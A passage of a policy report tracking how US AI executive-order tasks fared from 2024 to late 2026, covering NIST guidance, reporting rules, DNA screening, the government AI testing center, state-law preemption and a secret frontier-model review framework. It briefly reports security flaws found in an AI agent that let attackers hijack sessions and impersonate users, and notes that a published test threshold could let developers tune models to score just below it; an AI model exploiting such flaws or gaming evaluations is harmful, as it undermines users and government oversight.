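| Profile for generative AI (NIST AI 600-1) | July 26, 2024 | July 26, 2024 | Final, voluntary, apparently unchanged |
| Guidelines on misuse of powerful models (NIST AI 800-1) | July 26, 2024 | First draft July 26, 2024; second draft January 15, 2025 | Still a draft |
| Reports from developers to the Commerce Department | January 28, 2024 | Survey in January 2024; permanent rule proposed September 11, 2024 | No sign of a final rule |
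| Framework for screening synthetic DNA | April 27, 2024 | April 29, 2024 | Awaiting a revision due in August 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | No date | November 2023 | Renamed twice, still testing models |

### The generative AI profile

NIST's profile, which adapts its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, was published on the last day the order allowed. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), it was one of three final documents that NIST had issued as drafts earlier that year, so the agency also fitted a public draft into the 270 days. The actions the profile suggests are all voluntary. According to ANSI (2024), the private body that coordinates American standards, there are more than 200 of them, for managing 12 risks that range from made-up answers to disinformation.

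Some organizations have built on the AI 600-1 profile. In March 2026 the Secure Controls Framework, a catalog of security measures that companies use to organize their compliance work, published a mapping of the profile to its own controls. The mapping helps companies that already want to follow the profile, but it doesn't show that any company has changed what it does, because the catalog covers many other standards too.

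State law provides better evidence of use. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), an anonymous online tracker, lists Colorado, Texas and Virginia as states with legal protections for companies that follow NIST's framework. The Virginia entry is doubtful, because the governor vetoed the state's main AI bill in March 2025. But NIST released the framework nine months before Biden signed the 2023 order, so the order can't be credited with it.

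Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives the voluntary generative AI profile some legal weight without any federal rulemaking. A company accused of breaking the law can cite substantial compliance with the profile, or with a similar recognized framework, as part of its defense. It's hard to say how much this improves safety, because a company that follows only the easiest of the profile's 200 suggestions may be able to argue that it has substantially complied.

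Biden's order set a deadline for publishing the profile but not for updating it. NIST had not changed the profile by early 2026, and it doesn't cover AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, according to AI Era's *NIST AI 600-1* (2026). The Trump administration planned to revise the parent framework, but no draft had appeared by April 2026.

### The misuse guidelines that stayed a draft

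AI 800-1 dealt more directly with the most serious risks the order covered, such as a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon or break into computer networks. The order gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines for developers of these models. NIST published a first draft on the due date, and the White House counted the task as finished based on that draft.

NIST took comments on the first draft until September 2024 and received them from more than 70 experts. It released the second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the new draft added three appendices, which cover ways to measure misuse risk, chemical and biological misuse, and cybersecurity. It also put more weight on "marginal risk", the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without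 it, and gave more help to developers who release their models for anyone to download.

The comment period closed in March 2025, and NIST has not announced a final version. A year later, its web page for this work, *Guidelines* (2024), still had only the second draft. NIST has meanwhile published higher-numbered documents in the same series, including AI 800-3 on the statistics of model testing and AI 800-4 on practices and challenges after a system's release.

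The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, thought the first draft asked for things nobody yet knew how to do. SIIA wanted NIST to give technical guidance where it existed and label the remaining practices "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. SIIA has an interest in softer guidance, but its complaint about measurement was reasonable, and the new appendices partly addressed it. The document was becoming more useful when NIST stopped working on it.

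Developers can still follow the draft of AI 800-1, but a purchasing officer or state legislature is less likely to cite a draft because NIST could change or withdraw it. As a result, AI 800-1 has not been used the way AI 600-1 has in Texas.

NIST has since returned to part of this subject. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 24, 2026) asks for comments on a new draft about measuring uplift, the improvement in what people can do when a model helps them. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the government's new term for AI.) Measuring uplift is much the same problem as measuring marginal risk. Comments are open until February 22, 2027, so any final version will come at least two years and seven months after the original due date. It would cover how to measure a risk more than what a developer should do about it.

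### The duty to report large training runs

Commerce met the 90-day deadline for developers' reports with a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act, but it needed a rule to make the reporting permanent. The rule it proposed in September 2024 would have applied to companies that planned either of two things in the next six months:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations;
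- acquiring a computing cluster with fast internal connections (at least 300 gigabits per second) that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

These figures come from Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). A cluster at the second threshold, running at full speed, would reach the first threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, but the rule was clearly aimed at clusters that could train a reportable model within weeks.

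The proposed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report every quarter, and some would have had to confirm when they had nothing to report, according to the policy database AGORA. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the proposal, called the information vital to ensuring that AI systems were safe, reliable and hard to attack. But the rule would only have collected information. A company could have reported that its model failed a safety test and still released it, so any gain in safety would have depended on what the government did with the reports.

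Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. BIS proposed it 317 days after Biden signed the order and only 131 days before the next president took office, which left little time for public comments, revisions and another White House review. The survey had already met the order's deadline, so the department had no further deadline for finishing the permanent version.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the proposed reporting rule was still among the bureau's planned actions in September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked the order. This is weak evidence that anyone was working on the rule, because listing it on the agenda takes an agency almost no effort.

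The department could still ask companies for the information, because its power to run surveys comes from the 1950 act, not Biden's order. It is unclear whether any developer still answers the survey. The public does not know what the government learned from the test results companies shared in 2024, or whether it acted on them.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them, so someone could try to buy parts of a dangerous virus. The 2023 order covered this business because AI might make dangerous sequences easier to design. The companies are well placed to notice a suspicious request before they make the DNA.

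The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its screening framework on the Monday after its Saturday deadline. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office. Suppliers would have to attest that they checked customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and kept records, according to a forum post titled *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. In a second stage planned to start on October 13, 2026, suppliers would screen for more of the sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, including some from organisms that the government does not regulate,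 according to an explainer from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

The government first issued guidance on screening nucleic acid orders in 2010 and revised it in 2023, but it was voluntary both times. Biden's order made screening a condition of federal funding (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The framework still had two large gaps. It left out buyers without federal money, and it relied on suppliers to vouch for their own screening.

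The funding condition was due to start in 2025, so it was in effect for at most a few months before Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, on May 5 of that year. The order gave OSTP 90 days, until August 3, to revise or replace the framework. It also called for a revised policy on risky biological research within 120 days, and a strategy for research without federal funding, including legislative proposals, within 180 days.

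The deadline gave outside experts a chance to propose fixes for the framework's weaknesses. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, June 2025), published by a consortium of engineering biologists, proposed requiring suppliers to pass an outside test of their screening by January 1, 2026. This would have given grantees something they could check in place of the suppliers' own assurances. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the 180-day task and wanted Congress to extend screening to buyers without federal funding.

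OSTP has not published a revised framework, as far as outsiders can tell. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) released a letter to OSTP noting that more than 400 days had passed and asking whether a new version existed. In July the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether OSTP had finished either the framework or the policy on risky research, according to Legis1 (2026). In September, 13 months after the deadline, the health department was still promising on its page an update "once the new framework is available". OSTP may have finished a version internally, but suppliers and researchers can't follow it until they see it.

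The 90-day deadline may have left screening worse off than if Trump had not issued the order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* treats the 2024 requirements as countermanded and calls the future of screening uncertain. If that is right, the order removed a modest requirement and promised a better one, and the October 2026 date for stricter screening passed without a settled framework to apply it. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium screen orders under a shared protocol, which fills part of the gap, but the government does not require them to.

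### The institute and its tests

Commerce set up an AI safety institute inside NIST to carry out tasks Biden's order had given the department, including the misuse guidelines, though the order had not asked for an institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models, and it soon ran joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it within NIST. In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match the government's new term for AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

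The center's job changed less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center's newer duties include assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The center has no regulatory power, so the second duty is less awkward than it would be for a safety regulator.

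The testing provided the clearest case of improved safety. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. But both flaws were in one product, and companies have more reason to publicize problems they fixed than advice they ignored.

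Developers have kept cooperating with the center under both presidents. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Other agencies are starting to use the center's work. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, it will help evaluate AI when agencies buy it. Its partnership with the company Scale produced a first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

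The public sees much less of this work than it could. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research.

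NIST has posted items on three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and in November it posted two documents on testing practice. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the center's British counterpart measured how well Kimi K3 could turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Outsiders lack similar reports on the strongest American models. The White House has also kept secret the voluntary testing framework for such models that it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

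The center is also small and unstable. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead officials to soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more money and attention. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money, which suggests that it finds the tests useful, though it may also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

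### Which products survived the change of president?

The office survived best. It still tests models, and it has signed up more developers than it had under Biden. The new administration could keep the office because changing its name, leader and priorities didn't require an act of Congress or a rulemaking. That flexibility also explains why the office could abruptly stop reporting on American models.

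The finished guidance survived because nobody had to do anything to keep it. AI 600-1 stayed on NIST's website, and Texas could write it into law whatever the White House thought of it. But it becomes less useful as the technology changes unless someone updates it. The unfinished guidance fared worse because AI 800-1 needed one more decision from officials who had not ordered it.

The four products offer no evidence on how well a final rule lasts, so they don't show that binding rules survive worst. The reporting rule never became binding, and the DNA requirement was a condition attached to grants, which the White House could reopen with an order. If Commerce had finalized the reporting rule in 2024, the Trump administration would normally have needed another rulemaking to repeal it, and companies would have had to keep reporting in the meantime unless the department chose not to enforce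 it.

What happened to each product after January 2025 seems to have depended more on how far along it was than on what kind of product it was. AI 600-1 needed no further work, and the institute already had staff and two signed agreements. The misuse guidelines and the reporting rule still needed final texts, which were never issued. The DNA framework is the exception. It was complete, but the new president still chose to reopen it.

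## What became of the AI deadlines set in 2025?

President Trump's first AI order of 2025 set two deadlines, and officials came within ten days of both. His December 2025 order on state AI laws set four firm deadlines, and agencies met one. Three agency products due on March 11, 2026 were still missing in late April and apparently remain unfinished.

### A plan and two memos

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave OMB 60 days to revise Biden's two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. OMB issued the replacements on April 3, ten days after the March 24 deadline.

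Senior White House advisers had 180 days, until July 22, to send the president a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* that month, so the advisers were at most nine days late. They may have been on time, because the deadline was for submitting the plan, not publishing it.

The broadest task in the order had no deadline. Trump told his advisers to review "immediately" everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. Nobody had to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone finished the review, or whether it explains why NIST's misuse guidelines and the Commerce Department's reporting rule stalled.

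### The Action Plan after a year

The Action Plan contains 103 recommendations, most without dates. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, compared them with the public evidence available on August 27, 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agency completed a public product | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
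| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Could not be verified | 33 | 32% |

The plan's 7 percent after 13 months is hard to compare with the 71 percent of Biden's dated tasks that Stanford HAI confirmed after six months, because many of the plan's recommendations are much broader than a typical task in Biden's order and agencies have no binding duty to carry them out. The 17 undated tasks in the two AI orders from Trump's first term are a closer match, and researchers could confirm only 4 of them.

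Agencies did best when they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document or opening a program. The Labor Department published a framework for teaching people about AI, and GSA negotiated deals that give agencies access to commercial AI systems. Results came more slowly when they depended on construction, money or other parties. The Commerce Department received 78 applications for a program to promote exports of American AI, but by late August it had not announced which ones it would support. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible federal sites for data centers in April 2025, before the plan existed, and later selected four for a first round. The Wilson Center found no completed data center that could be credited to the plan.

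Two of the plan's safety recommendations also appear to have stalled. The plan called for stronger enforcement of DNA screening and a way for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and the Wilson Center found neither. The Wilson Center treats Biden's 2024 screening framework as still in force, although other researchers consider it overridden. The plan also proposed a center for companies and the government to share information about AI-related security threats. Sixteen months later, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted that the newly elected Democratic majorities in Congress would ask CISA about its progress in setting one up.

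CISA has no due date, so it has never had to explain a delay. The government's AI testing center had no due date either, but it published several evaluations of foreign models, as the plan recommended, because it already had staff doing that work.

The Wilson Center also cites the later Executive Order 14365, and the process it created for challenging state AI laws, as evidence of progress on the plan. The center therefore counts an instruction as progress, even though agencies had not finished most of what they were told to do.

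### The order on state AI laws

The Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating AI in ways it considers burdensome. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a bill. Without a ban from Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, directing agencies to challenge state laws using powers they already had.

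The due dates below come from the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Days late are counted to December 5, 2026, unless the table gives another date.

| Task | Due | Status | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Justice Department) | January 10, 2026 | Set up by January 9 | None |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws (Commerce Department) | March 11, 2026 | No sign of it | 269 |
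| Issue a notice tying broadband money to state AI laws (Commerce Department) | March 11, 2026 | Not out by September 29 | At least 202 |
| Issue a policy statement on AI and deception (Federal Trade Commission) | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1, no sign of a final version | 112 for the proposal |
| Start a proceeding on a national reporting standard for AI models (FCC) | 90 days after the list | No sign of it | Not yet due |
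| Recommend a law to Congress (White House) | No date | Published in March 2026 | Not applicable |
| Assess whether other grants could carry similar conditions (all agencies) | No date | Agencies need not publish the result | Not applicable |

The Justice Department created its task force a day before the deadline, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The deadline applied only to creating the task force, and the department took longer to challenge a state law. On April 9 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI output that leads to unfair decisions about people. About two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The court agreed to let it join, according to Barnes &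 Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

The Justice Department's decision to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado was apparently its first court action against a state AI law since the order, 15 weeks after the task force began. The task force may not have been involved. The department did not answer when a reporter asked, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Still, the pressure on Colorado had some effect. After the department stepped in, the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

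### The list of state laws

The Commerce Department's list was the most important of the late products because other tasks depended on it. The department had to identify state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy and say which ones the task force should challenge. At a minimum, it had to name laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. It also had to consult four senior White House officials.

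The department had not published the list by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, and there is no sign that it has done so since. It did not respond to Axios' questions, so the reasons for the delay are unclear.

The list of state AI laws may have become harder to write as the year went on. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were still passing them, so any draft would soon have been out of date. LawAI, a legal research group, had presumed that the list would include Colorado's law, the only one Trump's order named, but Colorado has since repealed and replaced it.

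Politics may have mattered too. Axios reported that the White House was contacting legislators in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. A public list could have embarrassed those allies in a way that a phone call would not. This is speculation, but it would explain why the administration did not publish a list, even though it cared about the issue and its own lawyers could have used one.

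### The broadband notice

The order's strongest threat to the states was the loss of money from a $42 billion federal program to extend broadband internet. After states had planned their networks, up to $21 billion remained for other uses, such as mapping coverage or helping people get online. Trump told the Commerce Department to issue a notice making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for that money, as far as federal law allowed.

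The notice had to exclude the states identified in the list, but both were due on the same day. Even if the list had come out on time, the staff writing the notice would have had no time to use the published version. They could have worked from a draft, but the order's schedule allowed no delay in either document.

The broadband program belongs to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Days before the March deadline, NTIA said it needed more time to review comments on how states might use the leftover money, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). Officials then kept moving the date for guidance on the money:

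- In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators to expect a plan within two months.
- On June 30 NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).
- In early September NTIA said more guidance would not come right away, as reported by Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*.

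It is unclear how much of this delay came from the AI condition. NTIA's public explanation concerned how states could spend the money, not their AI laws. But the government had planned to release the guidance and the AI notice together, and states without AI laws have been waiting too. By late September, six senators, including two Republicans, were pressing for an answer.

In September, NTIA opened a new round of proposals to use the leftover money to build networks in places that earlier rounds had missed, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The agency said it would deal with other uses later and gave no date. Trump's order threatens only the money for uses other than building networks, so every dollar that goes to the new round leaves less money under threat.

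### The trade commission's statement

Trump gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices that it enforces overrides state laws that require AI models to change truthful answers. In April an FTC spokesman told Axios that the statement would come out "very soon", but the agency released it more than two months later.

The FTC published only a proposal on July 1, after its commissioners voted 2–0 to do so. The FTC (2026) invited comments until July 31, although it probably didn't need to, so it chose a slower procedure than necessary. It has apparently not published a final version. In one response, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to drop the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not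 make itself "the arbiter of truth".

The proposal's argument has three steps. Companies promote their AI systems as accurate, so customers reasonably expect answers without a hidden ideological slant. A company that secretly adds one therefore deceives them. If a state law requires the slant, the state requires deception, which federal law forbids.

The weak point in the FTC's argument is the word "secretly", because a company could obey both governments by telling customers that it had adjusted its model to follow state law. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer, points out that a clear enough disclaimer would solve the problem under the proposal's own terms. The FTC's remaining argument is that a state law can be an obstacle to what Congress wanted even when a company could follow both state and federal law. Courts have narrowed that doctrine, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "incoherent"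 when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

The proposal then commits to very little. It says federal law overrides state law "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", which is true of any state law and doesn't establish that a particular one conflicts. Moriarty is not a neutral critic, having advised Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, but this criticism rests on the proposal's wording.

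The FTC also lost its main example because of the delay. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the Colorado law was still on the books in April, but that the state had repealed it before the federal government targeted it in the proposal.

The statement might be more useful for a purpose Trump didn't intend. If a company's marketing can imply a promise that its AI is unbiased, it can also imply that the AI keeps personal data secure or doesn't favor paying advertisers. Moriarty thinks a future commission could use this reasoning to sue AI companies over a wide range of broken promises, even though the order was supposed to reduce the burden on those companies.

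### The communications regulator's step

The FCC has 90 days to start its proceeding once the Commerce Department identifies the onerous state laws. Had the department published its list on March 11, the FCC would have had until June 9. The department has not published the list, so the FCC has not missed its deadline. The department can delay that deadline indefinitely by not publishing.

The FCC could start without the list. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said after Trump signed the order that the agency would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. The FCC does not seem to have opened one.

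An earlier FCC inquiry into state AI laws is easy to mistake for this task. In September 2025, prompted by the Action Plan, Carr announced that the FCC would ask whether those laws were holding back the construction of communications networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*. That inquiry began before Trump signed the December order and did not concern a national reporting standard. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and two other organizations objected to the inquiry, arguing that Congress never gave the FCC power to override state AI rules. The same objection would apply to the task in the December order.

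The reporting standard matters more for AI safety than any other task the order gave an agency. The administration wanted it mainly to displace state laws, but it could also require developers nationwide to disclose information about their models. It is the only task in the order that might have replaced part of Biden's abandoned reporting rule, and it is the furthest from starting.

### What the on-time tasks had in common

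The administration promptly produced OMB's memos, the Action Plan, the task force and the recommendation to Congress. The White House or a single department could finish each one without waiting for another agency's work. None of the four imposed a duty or a penalty on anyone outside the federal government, so nobody had an immediate reason to challenge them in court.

The three late products lacked some or all of these advantages. Each was meant to pressure states legally or financially and relied on an argument that courts had not tested. The broadband notice also depended on the list. Axios described the three as hard assignments on a tight schedule for agencies that needed policies that would "stand up in court".

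There are too few tasks to show which of these obstacles mattered most. A change of president can't explain the delays, as it might for tasks left over from Biden's order, because Trump set these dates, was in office throughout and considered the subject a priority. Weaker public tracking might be part of the explanation. Biden's White House published a list of finished tasks at each main deadline, which would have made unfinished ones easy to notice. When Axios asked about the missed dates, Trump's spokesperson praised the administration's "bold and successful policy initiatives", and another official promised progress in the coming weeks and months.

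The deadlines seem to have made little difference. The White House had no due date for its recommendation to Congress and published it in under four months, while the FTC had 90 days and took more than six months to produce a proposal. The recommendation was also much easier to write, because it was four pages long, was closer to a list of priorities than a bill, and left Congress the hard part of drafting a law that could pass.

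## What did the 2026 order on frontier models produce?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, produced a framework that lets the government test the most capable AI models before release. An official said the administration had finished it around the August 1 deadline. Nobody has published it, so although it almost certainly exists, outsiders can't tell whether it is any good. With the December 2025 order on state AI laws, by contrast, outsiders could plainly see that some required products were missing.

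### Eight tasks with dates

Trump postponed an earlier version of the order in May. That version would have given the government 90 days to review a new model, while the final one allows up to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The postponement may have helped the agencies, because officials who had worked on the earlier version knew roughly what to expect before the deadlines began.

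The signed text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains eight tasks with dates.

| Task | Lead | Due | What would count as done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | "Appropriate and expeditious action" |
| Prioritize the defense of military systems | Defense Department | July 2 | The same |
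| Release directives and guidance on defending civilian agencies' systems | CISA | July 2 | Issued directives |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | July 2 | A body with companies taking part |
| Determine whether any grant money could support AI that finds vulnerabilities | OMB | July 2 | A decision, which could be "no" |
| Expand the U.S. Tech Force's routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists | OPM | August 1 | Wider routes, with no target for hires |
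| Develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Secret tests and a threshold |
| Design a voluntary framework for early government access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | A framework, not necessarily public |

Some of these deadlines are less strict than they look. Earlier AI orders often set no deadline for tasks such as "prioritize", because nobody can say when an agency has finished prioritizing something. A 30-day limit doesn't change that, and on day 30 an official can simply report having taken appropriate action.

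The hiring task has a similar weakness, because OPM could meet its deadline by opening a new way to apply, even if no one was hired through it. Defense One (2026) reported that the Tech Force had hired just 10 people by late May, about five months after its launch.

The clearinghouse was the most ambitious of the 30-day tasks. It would coordinate the search for software flaws so that groups didn't duplicate each other's scans, then confirm the flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would join voluntarily. The clearinghouse resembles the information-sharing center that the Action Plan had recommended the year before without setting a deadline.

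Whether the Treasury had a working clearinghouse by the July 2 deadline is harder to determine. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated a week later, still discusses the clearinghouse as a plan and notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. But the summary lists due dates without tracking completion, so it isn't evidence that the Treasury was late. The word "form" also sets a low bar, since a department can form a clearinghouse by naming its members, long before anyone has sent it a vulnerability.

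The evidence of delivery is much better for the framework.

### How the review works

The order sets out what a developer can do under the framework:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects government secrets, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. It depends on how well a model does on the classified cyber tests.
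2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end at the release to partners, not the public release. If partners then have exclusive access for a few weeks, the government could have more than 30 days before the public gets the model.

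The review considers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. NIST's testing center covers some of this gap by looking at biological and chemical risks under its own voluntary agreements. Under this order, though, NIST is only one of the agencies to be consulted.

The order also does not say what happens if a model does badly. Officials could warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to delay the release, and the developer could go ahead on day 31. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review could also miss something important if a major developer declines to take part, the threshold is too high, or 30 days is too short. It warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

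Under Biden's 2023 order, the Commerce Department required developers to report their own test results. The framework goes further in one respect, because the government gets the model and runs its own tests, which provide better evidence than a company's summary. However, developers can refuse to take part, unlike under the 2023 requirement.

The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) made a similar point ten days after the signing. An agency could therefore meet every deadline in the order and still do little about the risk that a model itself behaves dangerously.

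### Finished, but not published

The evidence that officials met the August 1 deadline is the administration's own statement, reported in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days after the deadline, the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished in September. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

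The framework does reasonably well on the two easier tests of whether an agency carried out an order, since it was apparently on time and was issued, at least to some people. Officials aren't the only source for the second claim. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big AI companies have read the framework.

The document fails the test of verification because outsiders can't check whether it includes the protections for companies' secrets that the order calls for, or whether it defines its main terms. They also can't tell how much developers use it. A company that gives the NSA early access has little reason to say so publicly, and the order does not require the government to publish a count.

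The government has decent reasons to keep some of this secret. If the threshold were published, a developer could train a model to score just below it. Publishing the tests might reveal which weaknesses the government knows how to exploit, and foreign intelligence services would want that information.

Those reasons apply to the tests, which the order classifies, but much less to the framework, which it does not classify. Officials could presumably publish how a developer applies, how long each step takes, who sees the model and how the government protects it, while keeping the tests and the threshold secret. Large parts of the framework may be too closely connected to the tests to publish, but outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the framework.

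The secrecy also harms competition. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework, Stan reports, and the preview largely left out open-source developers, who release models for anyone to download. A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller one may not know that its model would qualify. The staged release also suits open-source developers poorly, because the government can't restrict a model to trusted partners once anyone can download it. Checks before release therefore matter more for these models than for others.

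In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, published days before the deadline, Hess (2026) listed the main open questions as the exact review process, what counts as a frontier model and whether the review was truly voluntary. A finished framework should have settled at least the first two, but anyone who hasn't read it knows no more about them than in July.

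Secrecy may also help explain why the framework was on time. Three lead agencies had to agree on it and consult several more offices, which usually causes delays. But they did not have to take public comments, explain their legal reasoning or worry that a state or company would challenge the text in court. The late products of the December 2025 order faced all of these demands, or at least the risk of a lawsuit.

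### Is the review really voluntary?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or required government approval before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government has ended up with a licensing system in practice.

The argument rests mostly on government actions outside the framework. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American companies can supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but seeing a competitor's best models withdrawn for 19 days gives them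 a strong reason to take part in the framework voluntarily.

The order's disclaimer doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what "this section" authorizes and so leaves the government's other powers, including export controls, unchanged.

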